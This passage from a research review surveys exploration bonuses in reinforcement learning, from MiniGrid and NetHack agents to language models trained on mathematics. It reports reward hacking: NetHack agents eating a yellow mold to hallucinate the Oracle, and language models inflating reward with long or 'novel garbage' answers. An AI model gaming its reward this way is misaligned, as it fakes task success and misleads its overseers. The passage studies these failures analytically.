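However, only 4 of 20 runs learned to solve that task reliably, compared with all 20 using the hand-designed bonus from the first study. On this task, the hand-designed bonus rewarded only new views, picking up a key, and opening the door that was locked at the start, so its designer had already specified which objects mattered. In UnlockPickup, where it rewarded any pickup or door change, it did much worse than the bonus found by search.

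Metoyer then retrained agents on DoorKey-8x8 with the bonus found by the search and gave them the reset action. Successful runs fell from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20, and the average success rate over training fell from 83% to 14%, lower than the 29% for agents with no bonus. The search did not include a reset action, so it could not favour bonuses that withstand one. Metoyer recommends including likely exploits in the search environments, but this can protect an agent only from exploits the designer anticipates.

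## Can a bonus be aimed at the changes that matter?

A bonus that favours useful changes would be a more ambitious remedy than blocking exploits one by one. Raileanu and Rocktäschel left the problem of distinguishing desirable from undesirable impact to future work. They also suggested using symbolic information to characterise the agent's impact and considering the longer-term effects of its actions.

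The environment's dynamics alone are not enough to determine which changes are desirable, because that depends on the task. Draining a pond helps if the goal lies at the bottom and is disastrous if the task is to keep the fish alive, but a bonus based only on the dynamics is the same in both cases. The dynamics determine which options a change opens or closes, but not which option the agent needs for its task.

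The extrinsic reward can supply the missing information about which changes matter. EIPO uses it to set the size of the bonus. In *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, Cho and Tran (2026) use several intrinsic rewards but optimise the policy directly for the extrinsic reward. They report that their method outperformed those they compared it with. But a sparse reward gives almost no guidance until the agent first earns it. For that early stage, researchers have tried using experience from other environments and the general knowledge in language models.

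### Rare changes

C-BET (Change-Based Exploration Transfer), the method of *Interesting Object, Curious Agent* (2021), relies on experience from other environments. It treats rare changes as the interesting ones. Walking is common, picking up a key is rarer, and unlocking a door is rarer still because the agent needs the key first. The bonus is

rⁱ = 1/(N(c) + N(s′))

where N(s′) is the number of visits to the new state and N(c) is the number of times the agent has caused the change c. To identify c, the program joins the agent's views to the north, east, south and west into a panorama, then subtracts the panorama before the action from the one after it. Turning on the spot leaves the panorama as it was, so it counts as "no change".

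Suppose the agent opens a door, and it has now caused this change three times and reached the resulting state twice. The bonus is 1/(3 + 2) = 0.2. If the agent instead turns and sees something new, that counts as "no change", which has already occurred 600 times, so the bonus is only 1/(600 + 1), or about 0.0017. The bonus is large only when both counts are low.

The agent first explores without any task. At every step, the program resets the counts with probability 0.001, which keeps the bonus from fading. The exploration policy then stays frozen while the agent learns a task. For each action, the program adds the frozen policy's score to a second score, which the agent learns from extrinsic reward alone. The reward no longer includes the bonus, so the bonus cannot make a distraction optimal. The frozen policy can still slow learning if it gives high scores to the wrong actions.

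After exploring three MiniGrid environments, C-BET agents had some success on all ten test tasks before training on any of them. Agents with a lifetime count succeeded mainly in familiar environments, and agents with RND, ICM or RIDE did little better than random agents. After training on the tasks, only C-BET solved ObstructedMaze2Dlhb, in which balls block the locked doors, and it could do so even without the exploration phase. No method learned MultiRoomN12S10. In Habitat, a simulator of realistic indoor scenes, C-BET agents that had explored one apartment visited more than twice as many positions in new scenes as agents with the other bonuses.

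RIDE's poor result is hard to interpret. *Interesting Object, Curious Agent* attributes it to models that learn MiniGrid's simple dynamics too quickly, but RIDE's bonus does not depend on the forward model's error. RIDE had also explored all ten rooms of a changing maze without extrinsic reward in 2020. *Interesting Object, Curious Agent* gives RIDE's formula with the distance squared. If the code squared it too, a bonus of 0.05 would have shrunk to 0.0025.

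The change count contributed only part of C-BET's success. Agents without task training succeeded in 34% of episodes with the full bonus, 28% with state counts alone and 18% with change counts alone, averaged over ten tasks and three choices of exploration environments.

Counting changes should make a useless ball less attractive than it is under RIDE. Each new arrangement of balls is a new state, but the panorama is centred on the agent, so dropping a ball in front of it looks much the same wherever it stands, and N(c) rises with each drop. Doors can lose their value in the same way. An agent that opened many while exploring may have learned to neglect them, even if its next task depends on them. Rare changes can also be harmful, and according to the paper, dangerous objects could attract the agent.

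### A language model as the judge

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, used a language model to judge which events are promising. They worked with NetHack, which displays a short text message on 10% to 20% of its screens. Their method has four steps:

1. They collected about ten million observations from agents that were learning to maximise the game's score.
2. They showed 500,000 pairs of messages to Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and prompted it to choose the message that suggested better play, or neither.
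3. They trained a small network to give each message a score r, so that the probability of preferring message 1 to message 2 is e^r₁/(e^r₁ + e^r₂). With scores of 2 and 0, for example, the probability is 88%.
4. They trained new agents by reinforcement learning, with a bonus based on these scores.

If a message m scores below the median, the bonus is zero. Otherwise it is

rⁱ = r(m)/N(m)³

where N(m) is how often the message has appeared in the current episode. The second appearance pays an eighth as much as the first, and the total from one message can never exceed about 1.2 times the first payment. RIDE's square root sets no such limit.

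The count was essential here too, because without it agents fell into endless loops around armour and weapons. The language model rated these items highly, as an experienced player might, but the agents had no actions for using them.

The message "The door opens." was among the highest-scoring. Motif rewards opening doors because the language model associates open doors with progress, whereas RIDE rewards it because the view changes.

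Agents trained only on Motif's bonus scored higher in the game than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both did best. In two tasks that rewarded only reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon, Motif agents made clear progress, while agents with RND or no bonus never succeeded. In an easier version that required reaching only the second level, RND agents learned more slowly than Motif agents but ended up ahead of them.

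The bonus also discouraged behaviour that most players would dislike. Killing the player's own pet earns points, and agents trained on the score did it 99.4% of the time. Agents trained only on Motif's bonus did it 33.4% of the time, though that rate varied widely between runs.

A designer can also state a goal in the prompt. Compared with a prompt that gave no hints about the game, telling the language model to prefer gold led agents to collect 106% more gold, telling it to prefer combat led to 150% more kills, and telling it to prefer going downstairs led to 17% more descents.

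### Misalignment by composition

In NetHack's oracle task, the agent gets a reward of 50 for finding a character called the Oracle, who lives more than five levels down. Motif agents with both rewards succeeded about 30% of the time, yet they almost never left the first level.

Instead, the agents waited for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate its corpse, which made them hallucinate. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters. They then stayed near a monster without attacking it until it happened to look like the Oracle, and the program counted the task as complete.

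Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*, where two rewards that lead to aligned behaviour separately produce misaligned behaviour together. Agents with only the extrinsic reward did not discover the trick, but they also made no meaningful progress on the task, so this is weak evidence that the extrinsic reward was safe. The extrinsic reward's test for success already accepted a hallucinated Oracle. Motif's bonus may simply have taught the agents to survive for the thousands of turns that the trick requires.

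The follow-up test supports this reading. When Klissarov and colleagues stopped counting success during hallucination, Motif agents still solved the task, though less often. Removing the bonus once an agent had learned to survive would test the explanation further. If the agent kept hallucinating, the extrinsic reward alone would be enough to sustain the behaviour.

Hallucinating the Oracle earns the full extrinsic reward, so policy-invariant shaping would not prevent this kind of failure, and the trick does not distract the agent from that reward.

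The behaviour also depended on the wording of the prompt. Given a prompt with nearly the same meaning, the agents learned to go down the dungeon and find the real Oracle. The rewording made no significant difference on the score task, so a designer could test a prompt on one task and miss its effect on another.

### Goals proposed by a language model

A language model can also suggest what to do next. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) presents a version called ELLM. At each step, a program describes the agent's surroundings in words, and the language model proposes goals such as "chop tree". Another program describes what the agent's action achieved. The bonus is the similarity between this description and the closest goal, measured with text embeddings, or zero if the similarity is below a threshold. The agent can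 earn the bonus for each goal only once per episode.

Du and colleagues tested ELLM in Crafter with extra actions, some of them nonsensical, such as eating a zombie. Without extrinsic reward, ELLM agents unlocked about six achievements per episode. Agents with RND or other novelty bonuses unlocked fewer than three, and agents rewarded for a hand-made list of sensible goals unlocked nine.

The researchers then trained new agents on seven specific tasks, using the ELLM agents' policies to choose half of the exploratory actions. As in C-BET, the bonus influenced what the new agents tried but wasn't part of their reward. ELLM was the only method with some success on all seven tasks.

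Many of the goals were still poor ones:

| Kind of goal | Share of suggestions | Share of rewarded goals |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible and achievable | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Against common sense | 16.4% | 32.4% |
| Wrong for the situation | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| Impossible in the game | 5.0% | 0% |

Impossible goals did no direct harm, because the agent could never collect a reward for them. Goals that defied common sense made up nearly a third of those rewarded. Leaving out a useful goal can be worse. The language model never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which a player needs to mine stone, so ELLM gave no reward for learning this step.

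A second test used Housekeep, a simulated home where the agent has to put misplaced objects where they belong. During exploration, ELLM agents did better than the others in three of four rooms. Their lead was largest in the two rooms where the language model identified 86% and 88% of the correct placements, compared with 50% and 67% in the other two.

### Successors from 2024 to 2026

ELLM queries a language model for every observation, which is impractical over billions of steps. Motif avoids this but needs a varied set of observations in advance. Klissarov and colleagues got theirs by training agents on the game's score for a billion steps, so Motif's success on sparse-reward tasks relied partly on a dense reward.

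*Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) introduced ONI, a system that removes this requirement. A language model labels messages as helpful or unhelpful while the agent trains, and a classifier learns to predict the labels. The language model labelled about 810,000 messages over two billion steps, roughly one per 2,500 steps. ONI matched Motif on every task except the oracle task, where a higher success rate may only mean more hallucination.

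A simplified version of ELLM, which compared messages with goals by their individual words, performed nearly as well as both methods on these tasks. But it produced almost identical agents for "collect gold but do not kill monsters" and the opposite goal, since both use nearly the same words. ONI's agents behaved differently under the two goals. The standard NetHack tasks may not require much understanding of language, and good results on them are weak evidence that a bonus would lead an agent to follow a subtler instruction.

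In *SENSEI*, Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to images. They had GPT-4 compare pairs of images and choose the more interesting one, then trained a reward model on its choices. SENSEI adds this reward to a bonus for disagreement among forward models, and gives that bonus more weight once the agent has reached an interesting state. In two MiniHack tasks, SENSEI agents interacted with keys, doors and chests more often than Plan2Explore agents, which had only the disagreement bonus.

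With only the reward for interesting images, agents often carried the key to the chest and then stayed beside it. The language model had correctly identified this situation as promising, but agents earned a reward at every step they stood there, and opening the chest ended the episode. Adding the disagreement reward helped because the agents had not yet learned to predict what would happen when they opened the chest.

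*What You Think is What You See* (2026) applies curiosity to vision-language model agents. Its method, GLANCE, gives the agent a bonus based on the mismatch between the outcome it predicts in words and what it then sees. This directs exploration towards mistakes in the agent's understanding. But the mismatch is still a prediction error, so GLANCE could still suffer from the noisy TV problem.

### Paying for change and charging for it

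Work on AI safety has often treated impact as something to discourage. A robot that knocks over a vase on its way to the goal may earn the full extrinsic reward, because its designers didn't think to include the vase in the reward function. An *impact penalty* lowers the agent's reward when it causes such side effects.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues proposed *relative reachability* in 2018. It compares the current state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing:

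penalty = average over all states x of max(0, R(baseline, x) − R(current, x))

Here R(s, x) is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. If an action makes 60% of states permanently unreachable, and the agent could otherwise have reached them easily, the penalty is close to 0.6. An action that only makes more states reachable has no penalty.

*Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced in 2019, uses a set of auxiliary goals unrelated to the task. It penalises an action for improving or worsening the agent's ability to pursue these goals, compared with doing nothing. Suppose a gate is about to lock for good, and an auxiliary goal behind it is worth 0.7 to an agent that can get through. Holding the gate open would incur a penalty of 0.7 for that goal, but no penalty under relative reachability.

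A single environment can call for both a bonus and a penalty. Suppose an agent in a maze must open a door to find the goal, and a vase stands in the corridor. An impact reward encourages both opening the door and smashing the vase, while a penalty on all change discourages both. Adding the two does not help if they measure the same distance d, because ωd − βd = (ω − β)d, which has the same sign for every change.

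Relative reachability can separate opening the door from smashing the vase because the agent can close the door again but cannot repair the vase. Suppose each change moves the embedding by 0.5, the bonus coefficient is 0.1, the penalty's weight is 0.2, and smashing the vase has a reachability penalty of 0.6. Opening the door then earns about 0.05, and smashing the vase earns 0.05 − 0.12 = −0.07.

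Reversibility is still a poor guide to what the task needs. The agent can always put a useless ball back, so moving it would continue to earn a bonus. In MiniGrid, opening a box destroys it, and unlocking a door is permanent. An agent in the Obstructed Maze has to open boxes and unlock doors, so relative reachability would penalise it for making progress.

In 2021, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues trained a network to put pairs of events in chronological order. If two events always occur in the same order, the step between them is probably irreversible. They used the network to estimate which steps were irreversible and discourage them during exploration, including in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Their method does not include an impact reward, so their results don't show how well the two would work together.

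A language model's preferences could provide both rewards and penalties, since they rank bad events as well as good ones. Motif's reward model gave some of its lowest scores to messages about kicking the player's kitten. But Klissarov and colleagues set every score below the median to zero to reduce noise, so the agent received no penalty for kicking it. Keeping the low scores as penalties would preserve this information, but it would also preserve more of the language model's mistakes. Whether an event earned a reward or a penalty would also depend on the prompt. When the researchers prompted the language model to prefer combat, the resulting reward encouraged agents to attack their pets.

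## Do the same problems arise when language models are trained with exploration bonuses?

A language model that learns mathematics by reinforcement learning writes its reasoning one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and usually gets a single reward after a program checks its final answer. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) treats the text so far as the state, the next token as the action and the whole answer as an episode. An early mistake can spoil everything after it. If a solution takes 40 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it succeeds in about 1.5% of attempts.

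Many of these systems learn with GRPO, an algorithm in which the model writes a group of answers to the same problem. Each answer gets a score, called its *advantage*:

A = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and one answer out of eight is correct. The correct answer has an advantage of 2.65, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.38. If all eight are wrong, their rewards are the same and the model has nothing to learn from, like an agent that has never reached the goal of its maze.

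### What takes the place of a state

Bonuses based on dynamics are hard to apply to language models. When a model only writes text, the next state is always the old text plus the new token, so a forward model has nothing to learn. An inverse model could identify the action by reading the last token. RIDE's episodic count would also be useless, because the text grows at every step and no state repeats within an answer. The language model still has to learn which texts lead to a correct answer.

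Researchers have therefore mostly rewarded unfamiliar or varied text. *Count Counts* (2025) estimates visit counts from the model's *hidden states*, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) applies an elliptical bonus, the kind E3B uses, to hidden states. In *CDE* (2025), Dai, Song and colleagues tried turning an embedding of each answer into a short code and counting the codes. Most answers got the same code or a neighbouring one, so the counts hardly distinguished one line of reasoning from another.

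### Paying for surprising answers

Dai and colleagues then rewarded the model for answers to which it assigned low probability. Their bonus B is the average of −log p over the answer's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token before choosing it. A token with a probability of 0.9 contributes 0.11, and one with a probability of 0.1 contributes 2.30.

This bonus has its own version of the noisy TV problem. A model can raise B by choosing words more randomly, and as long as it stays random, the bonus doesn't fade. Dai and colleagues limit the damage by capping the bonus at a fraction of the ordinary reward:

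total reward = r + ω min(|r|/κ, αB)

Here α scales the bonus, κ sets the cap, and ω is the bonus coefficient. For example, with ω = 1 and κ = 2, the bonus can raise a wrong answer's reward from −1 to at most −0.5, no matter how unusual its wording is.

They trained a model with four billion parameters and averaged its accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks. GRPO scored 48.2% both without a bonus and with a constant ω. Lowering ω during training raised the score to 48.7% with a linear schedule, 49.7% with a cosine schedule and 50.6% with a schedule that kept ω high and then cut it abruptly. On the two AIME competition papers, the best version gained about 2.5 points, or less than one problem on a paper of 30. The gains are small, but the constant bonus didn't improve the score, which is consistent with the problems that lasting bonuses cause in games and mazes.

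### Paying for variety

*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DIVER, which rewards an answer for differing from the others in its group. One measure of difference compares the wording. Another is the share of the answer's formulas that appear in no other answer, so an answer with five formulas, two of them unique, scores 0.4.

Hu and colleagues warn that variety is considerably easier to achieve than correctness, especially on hard problems. They use three safeguards:

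1. They clip the bonus at a fixed maximum.
2. They gradually lower its coefficient during training.
3. They pay it only for correct answers.

They tested the third safeguard by removing it. When all answers or only wrong ones could earn the bonus, answers became extremely long, because longer texts can vary more, and test accuracy fell sharply. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy remained poor.

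A small coefficient would not have been enough, probably because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels the size of the bonus when all the answers are wrong. If seven of eight wrong answers earn a bonus of 0.01 and the most unusual one earns 0.02, the unusual answer's advantage is 2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would get. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) avoids this by adding its bonus after computing the advantages.

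The DIVER paper also describes the bonus as potential-based, with the variety of the text so far as the potential, and offers a proof that it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The guarantee does not hold here because it requires the potential to be zero when the episode ends. DIVER's total bonus is the variety of the finished answer, so setting that to zero would remove the bonus. The protection therefore has to come from the three safeguards.

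DIVER did better with them than ordinary training did. On a seven-billion-parameter model, the version that combined both measures averaged 43.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 40.7% for a version of GRPO with looser limits on updates, and 58.8% against 55.2% on three benchmarks outside mathematics. One version of DIVER solved 50.0% of the 2025 AIME problems at least once in 32 attempts, which was 6.7 points, or two problems out of 30, more than the next-best method.

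### A separate model for exploring

An exploration bonus can reduce accuracy even when it is given only for correct answers. Suppose a familiar method works 90% of the time and an unusual one 80% of the time, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a bonus of 0.2 if that answer used the unusual method. The average reward is 0.90 for the familiar method and 0.96 for the unusual one, so the model gets more reward by choosing the less reliable method.

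In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) found a small loss of this kind with an RND bonus computed from hidden states. When wrong answers could also earn the bonus, training became unstable, since a model could increase its reward by writing what they call "novel garbage". They then limited the bonus to correct answers, but adding it to DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, still lowered mathematics scores slightly. The model also scored lower than before training on tests of general knowledge, logic and following instructions, and the reward could not correct this damage because it covered only mathematics.

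Their remedy, ExpDis, keeps the bonus away from the model that people will use:

1. An *explorer* trains with the novelty bonus.
2. A filter keeps its correct answers, discards any that run too long or repeat themselves, and selects the shortest one for each problem.
3. A *student* learns to imitate up to 500 of these answers.
4. The student then trains with DAPO on correctness alone.

C-BET and ELLM also kept the bonus out of the reward for the final task. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with one attempt per problem. All the trained versions had the same budget of reinforcement-learning updates.

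| Model | Before training | DAPO | DAPO plus bonus | ExpDis, one round | ExpDis, several rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 43.4% | 45.6% | 45.1% | 48.9% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.1% | 62.6% | 62.2% | 64.7% | 66.5% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 28.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 32.2% | 34.8% |

Adding the bonus directly lowers performance by about half a point or less, though it does so in all three models. This doesn't necessarily contradict DIVER's gains, because DIVER clips its bonus and lowers it during training, whereas Punjwani and Goldblum kept the coefficient at 0.5 in this comparison.

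The filter is essential to ExpDis. On the 2024 AIME problems, the smallest model scored 50.1% with DAPO, 49.8% when the student learned from unfiltered answers, and 52.8% with the full method. Separating the benefit of novelty from that of filtering and imitation would require an explorer trained without the bonus.

### Prediction error as a warning

Prediction error, which RND uses to find things worth exploring, can also indicate things to avoid. In *best-of-N* selection, a language model writes N answers, a second network called a *reward model* scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. A larger N makes it more likely that the answers include a good one, but also that they include a bad one that the reward model scores too highly.

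Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a predictor to reproduce the reward model's hidden states on typical answers. Its error is large on unusual ones, and they subtract it from the score:

cautious score = reward-model score − λ × prediction error

With λ = 0.5, an answer with a score of 2.6 and an error of 2.0 ends up at 1.6, which is lower than the 1.75 for an answer with a score of 2.0 and an error of 0.5.

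The table shows accuracy at the best N and then at N = 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | With the penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% / 71.5% | 82.6% / 81.1% | 81.3% / 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% / 8.5% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 13.6% / 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% / 1.7% | 18.5% / 11.0% | 22.9% / 22.1% |

The predictor had trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, yet the penalty also helped on the other two problem sets. On those, choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model worked best, so part of the benefit came from reducing the influence of a reward model that scored answers poorly. On GSM8K, predicting a random network's output, as in ordinary RND, worked much less well than predicting the reward model's hidden states. Its best accuracy at N = 512 was 74.9%, against 81.0% for the hidden states in the same comparison.

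Because prediction error measures how unusual an answer is regardless of its quality, the penalty would also count against a correct answer that used an unfamiliar method, which is what an exploration bonus is supposed to find.

### Agents with something to discover

Language models that use tools or play games have to learn the dynamics of their environment. A model cannot work out from its own text what a web page contains or whether a drawer is locked. In ALFWorld, a text-based household game, an agent has to learn such dynamics and earns a reward only for completing a chore.

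Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* that the size of a change in the text an agent reads is a poor guide to how valuable the change is. Opening a cabinet may reveal a long list of objects irrelevant to the chore, while heating a mug may produce only one short line even though the chore requires it. An impact reward computed from the text could easily favour opening the cabinet.

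The WM-PPO method adds no bonus for novelty or change. At each step the agent proposes several actions, a world model predicts what the agent would read after each one, and a *critic* estimates the chance of success from there. Training then favours the actions with higher estimates, and gives these comparisons more weight where similar ones have been reliable. The success rate rose from 63.5% with PPO to 87.5% with WM-PPO in ALFWorld, and from 39.3% to 52.9% in ScienceWorld, a harder text game.

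This measures task relevance much more directly than RIDE does, but the critic learns from successes and failures, so it can't guide an agent that has never succeeded. The world model also predicts discoveries poorly. It exactly predicted 99.7% of the observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% of those that revealed new objects.

In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) penalised repetition because they expected a strong reward for novelty to draw agents into varied but irrelevant behaviour. An agent gets no reward for new observations, but it loses one fortieth of the success reward whenever it reads something it has already read in the same episode.

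The agent therefore cannot gain from rearranging objects forever. In the two-door example, the room of loose objects would be worth zero, and the door to the goal would be the better choice whatever the size of the penalty, as long as the route had no repeated views. But the penalty does not distinguish useful from useless novelty. In most of its failed episodes, the agent was still finding new observations when time ran out.

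In a controlled comparison after 100 training steps, the penalty cut repeated observations in familiar ALFWorld homes from 59.3% of steps to 37.0%. In unfamiliar homes, the share of episodes in which the agent found the object it needed rose from 64.8% to 85.9%. After 300 training steps, the agent with the penalty completed 94.0% of ALFWorld tasks and 78.3% of tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop. PPO completed 54.4% and 51.5%, but those figures come from an earlier paper, so the penalty may not account for the whole difference.

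### Thirty hours on an island

Language-model agents can also explore without any exploration bonus. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues at MIT (2026) put 13 Claude Opus 4.7 agents on separate copies of a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent had 30 hours and no task. The island and the agent's working context reset every hour, but the agent kept its notes.

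The agents received no reward of any kind, and their weights did not change. They were given a text file describing them as curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. They climbed, built towers, drew patterns with the cubes and tested how thrown objects behaved.

The researchers then gave each agent four tasks, with an hour for each, and compared it with copies that had never been on the island. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with two of the 13 newcomers. Experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, while newcomers put 3.5 there. More than half of the newcomers failed to throw a block onto that point without climbing, compared with three of the experienced agents. The two groups did about equally well at building one tall tower.

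Unassigned exploration can therefore teach an agent things that help with later tasks. But the experiment did not test a curiosity reward, and it cannot show that free exploration is better than assigned practice, because the comparison agents had no practice. The exploring agents also had no task during the 30 hours, so exploration could not distract them from one.

Editing the notes showed how the experience helped. Throwing the rock hard enough creates extra cubes, and when Cloos and colleagues deleted every mention of this trick from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two while its other scores stayed the same. Another agent had wrongly noted that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them, and it built taller towers after the researchers deleted that note.

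How an agent spent its time also affected what it learned. One agent drew a figure on the ground every hour for 25 hours, checking a list of its earlier figures to avoid repeating one. It was the only agent that never recorded how to jump onto the raised platforms, and it did not reach one during the 30 hours or in the tests.
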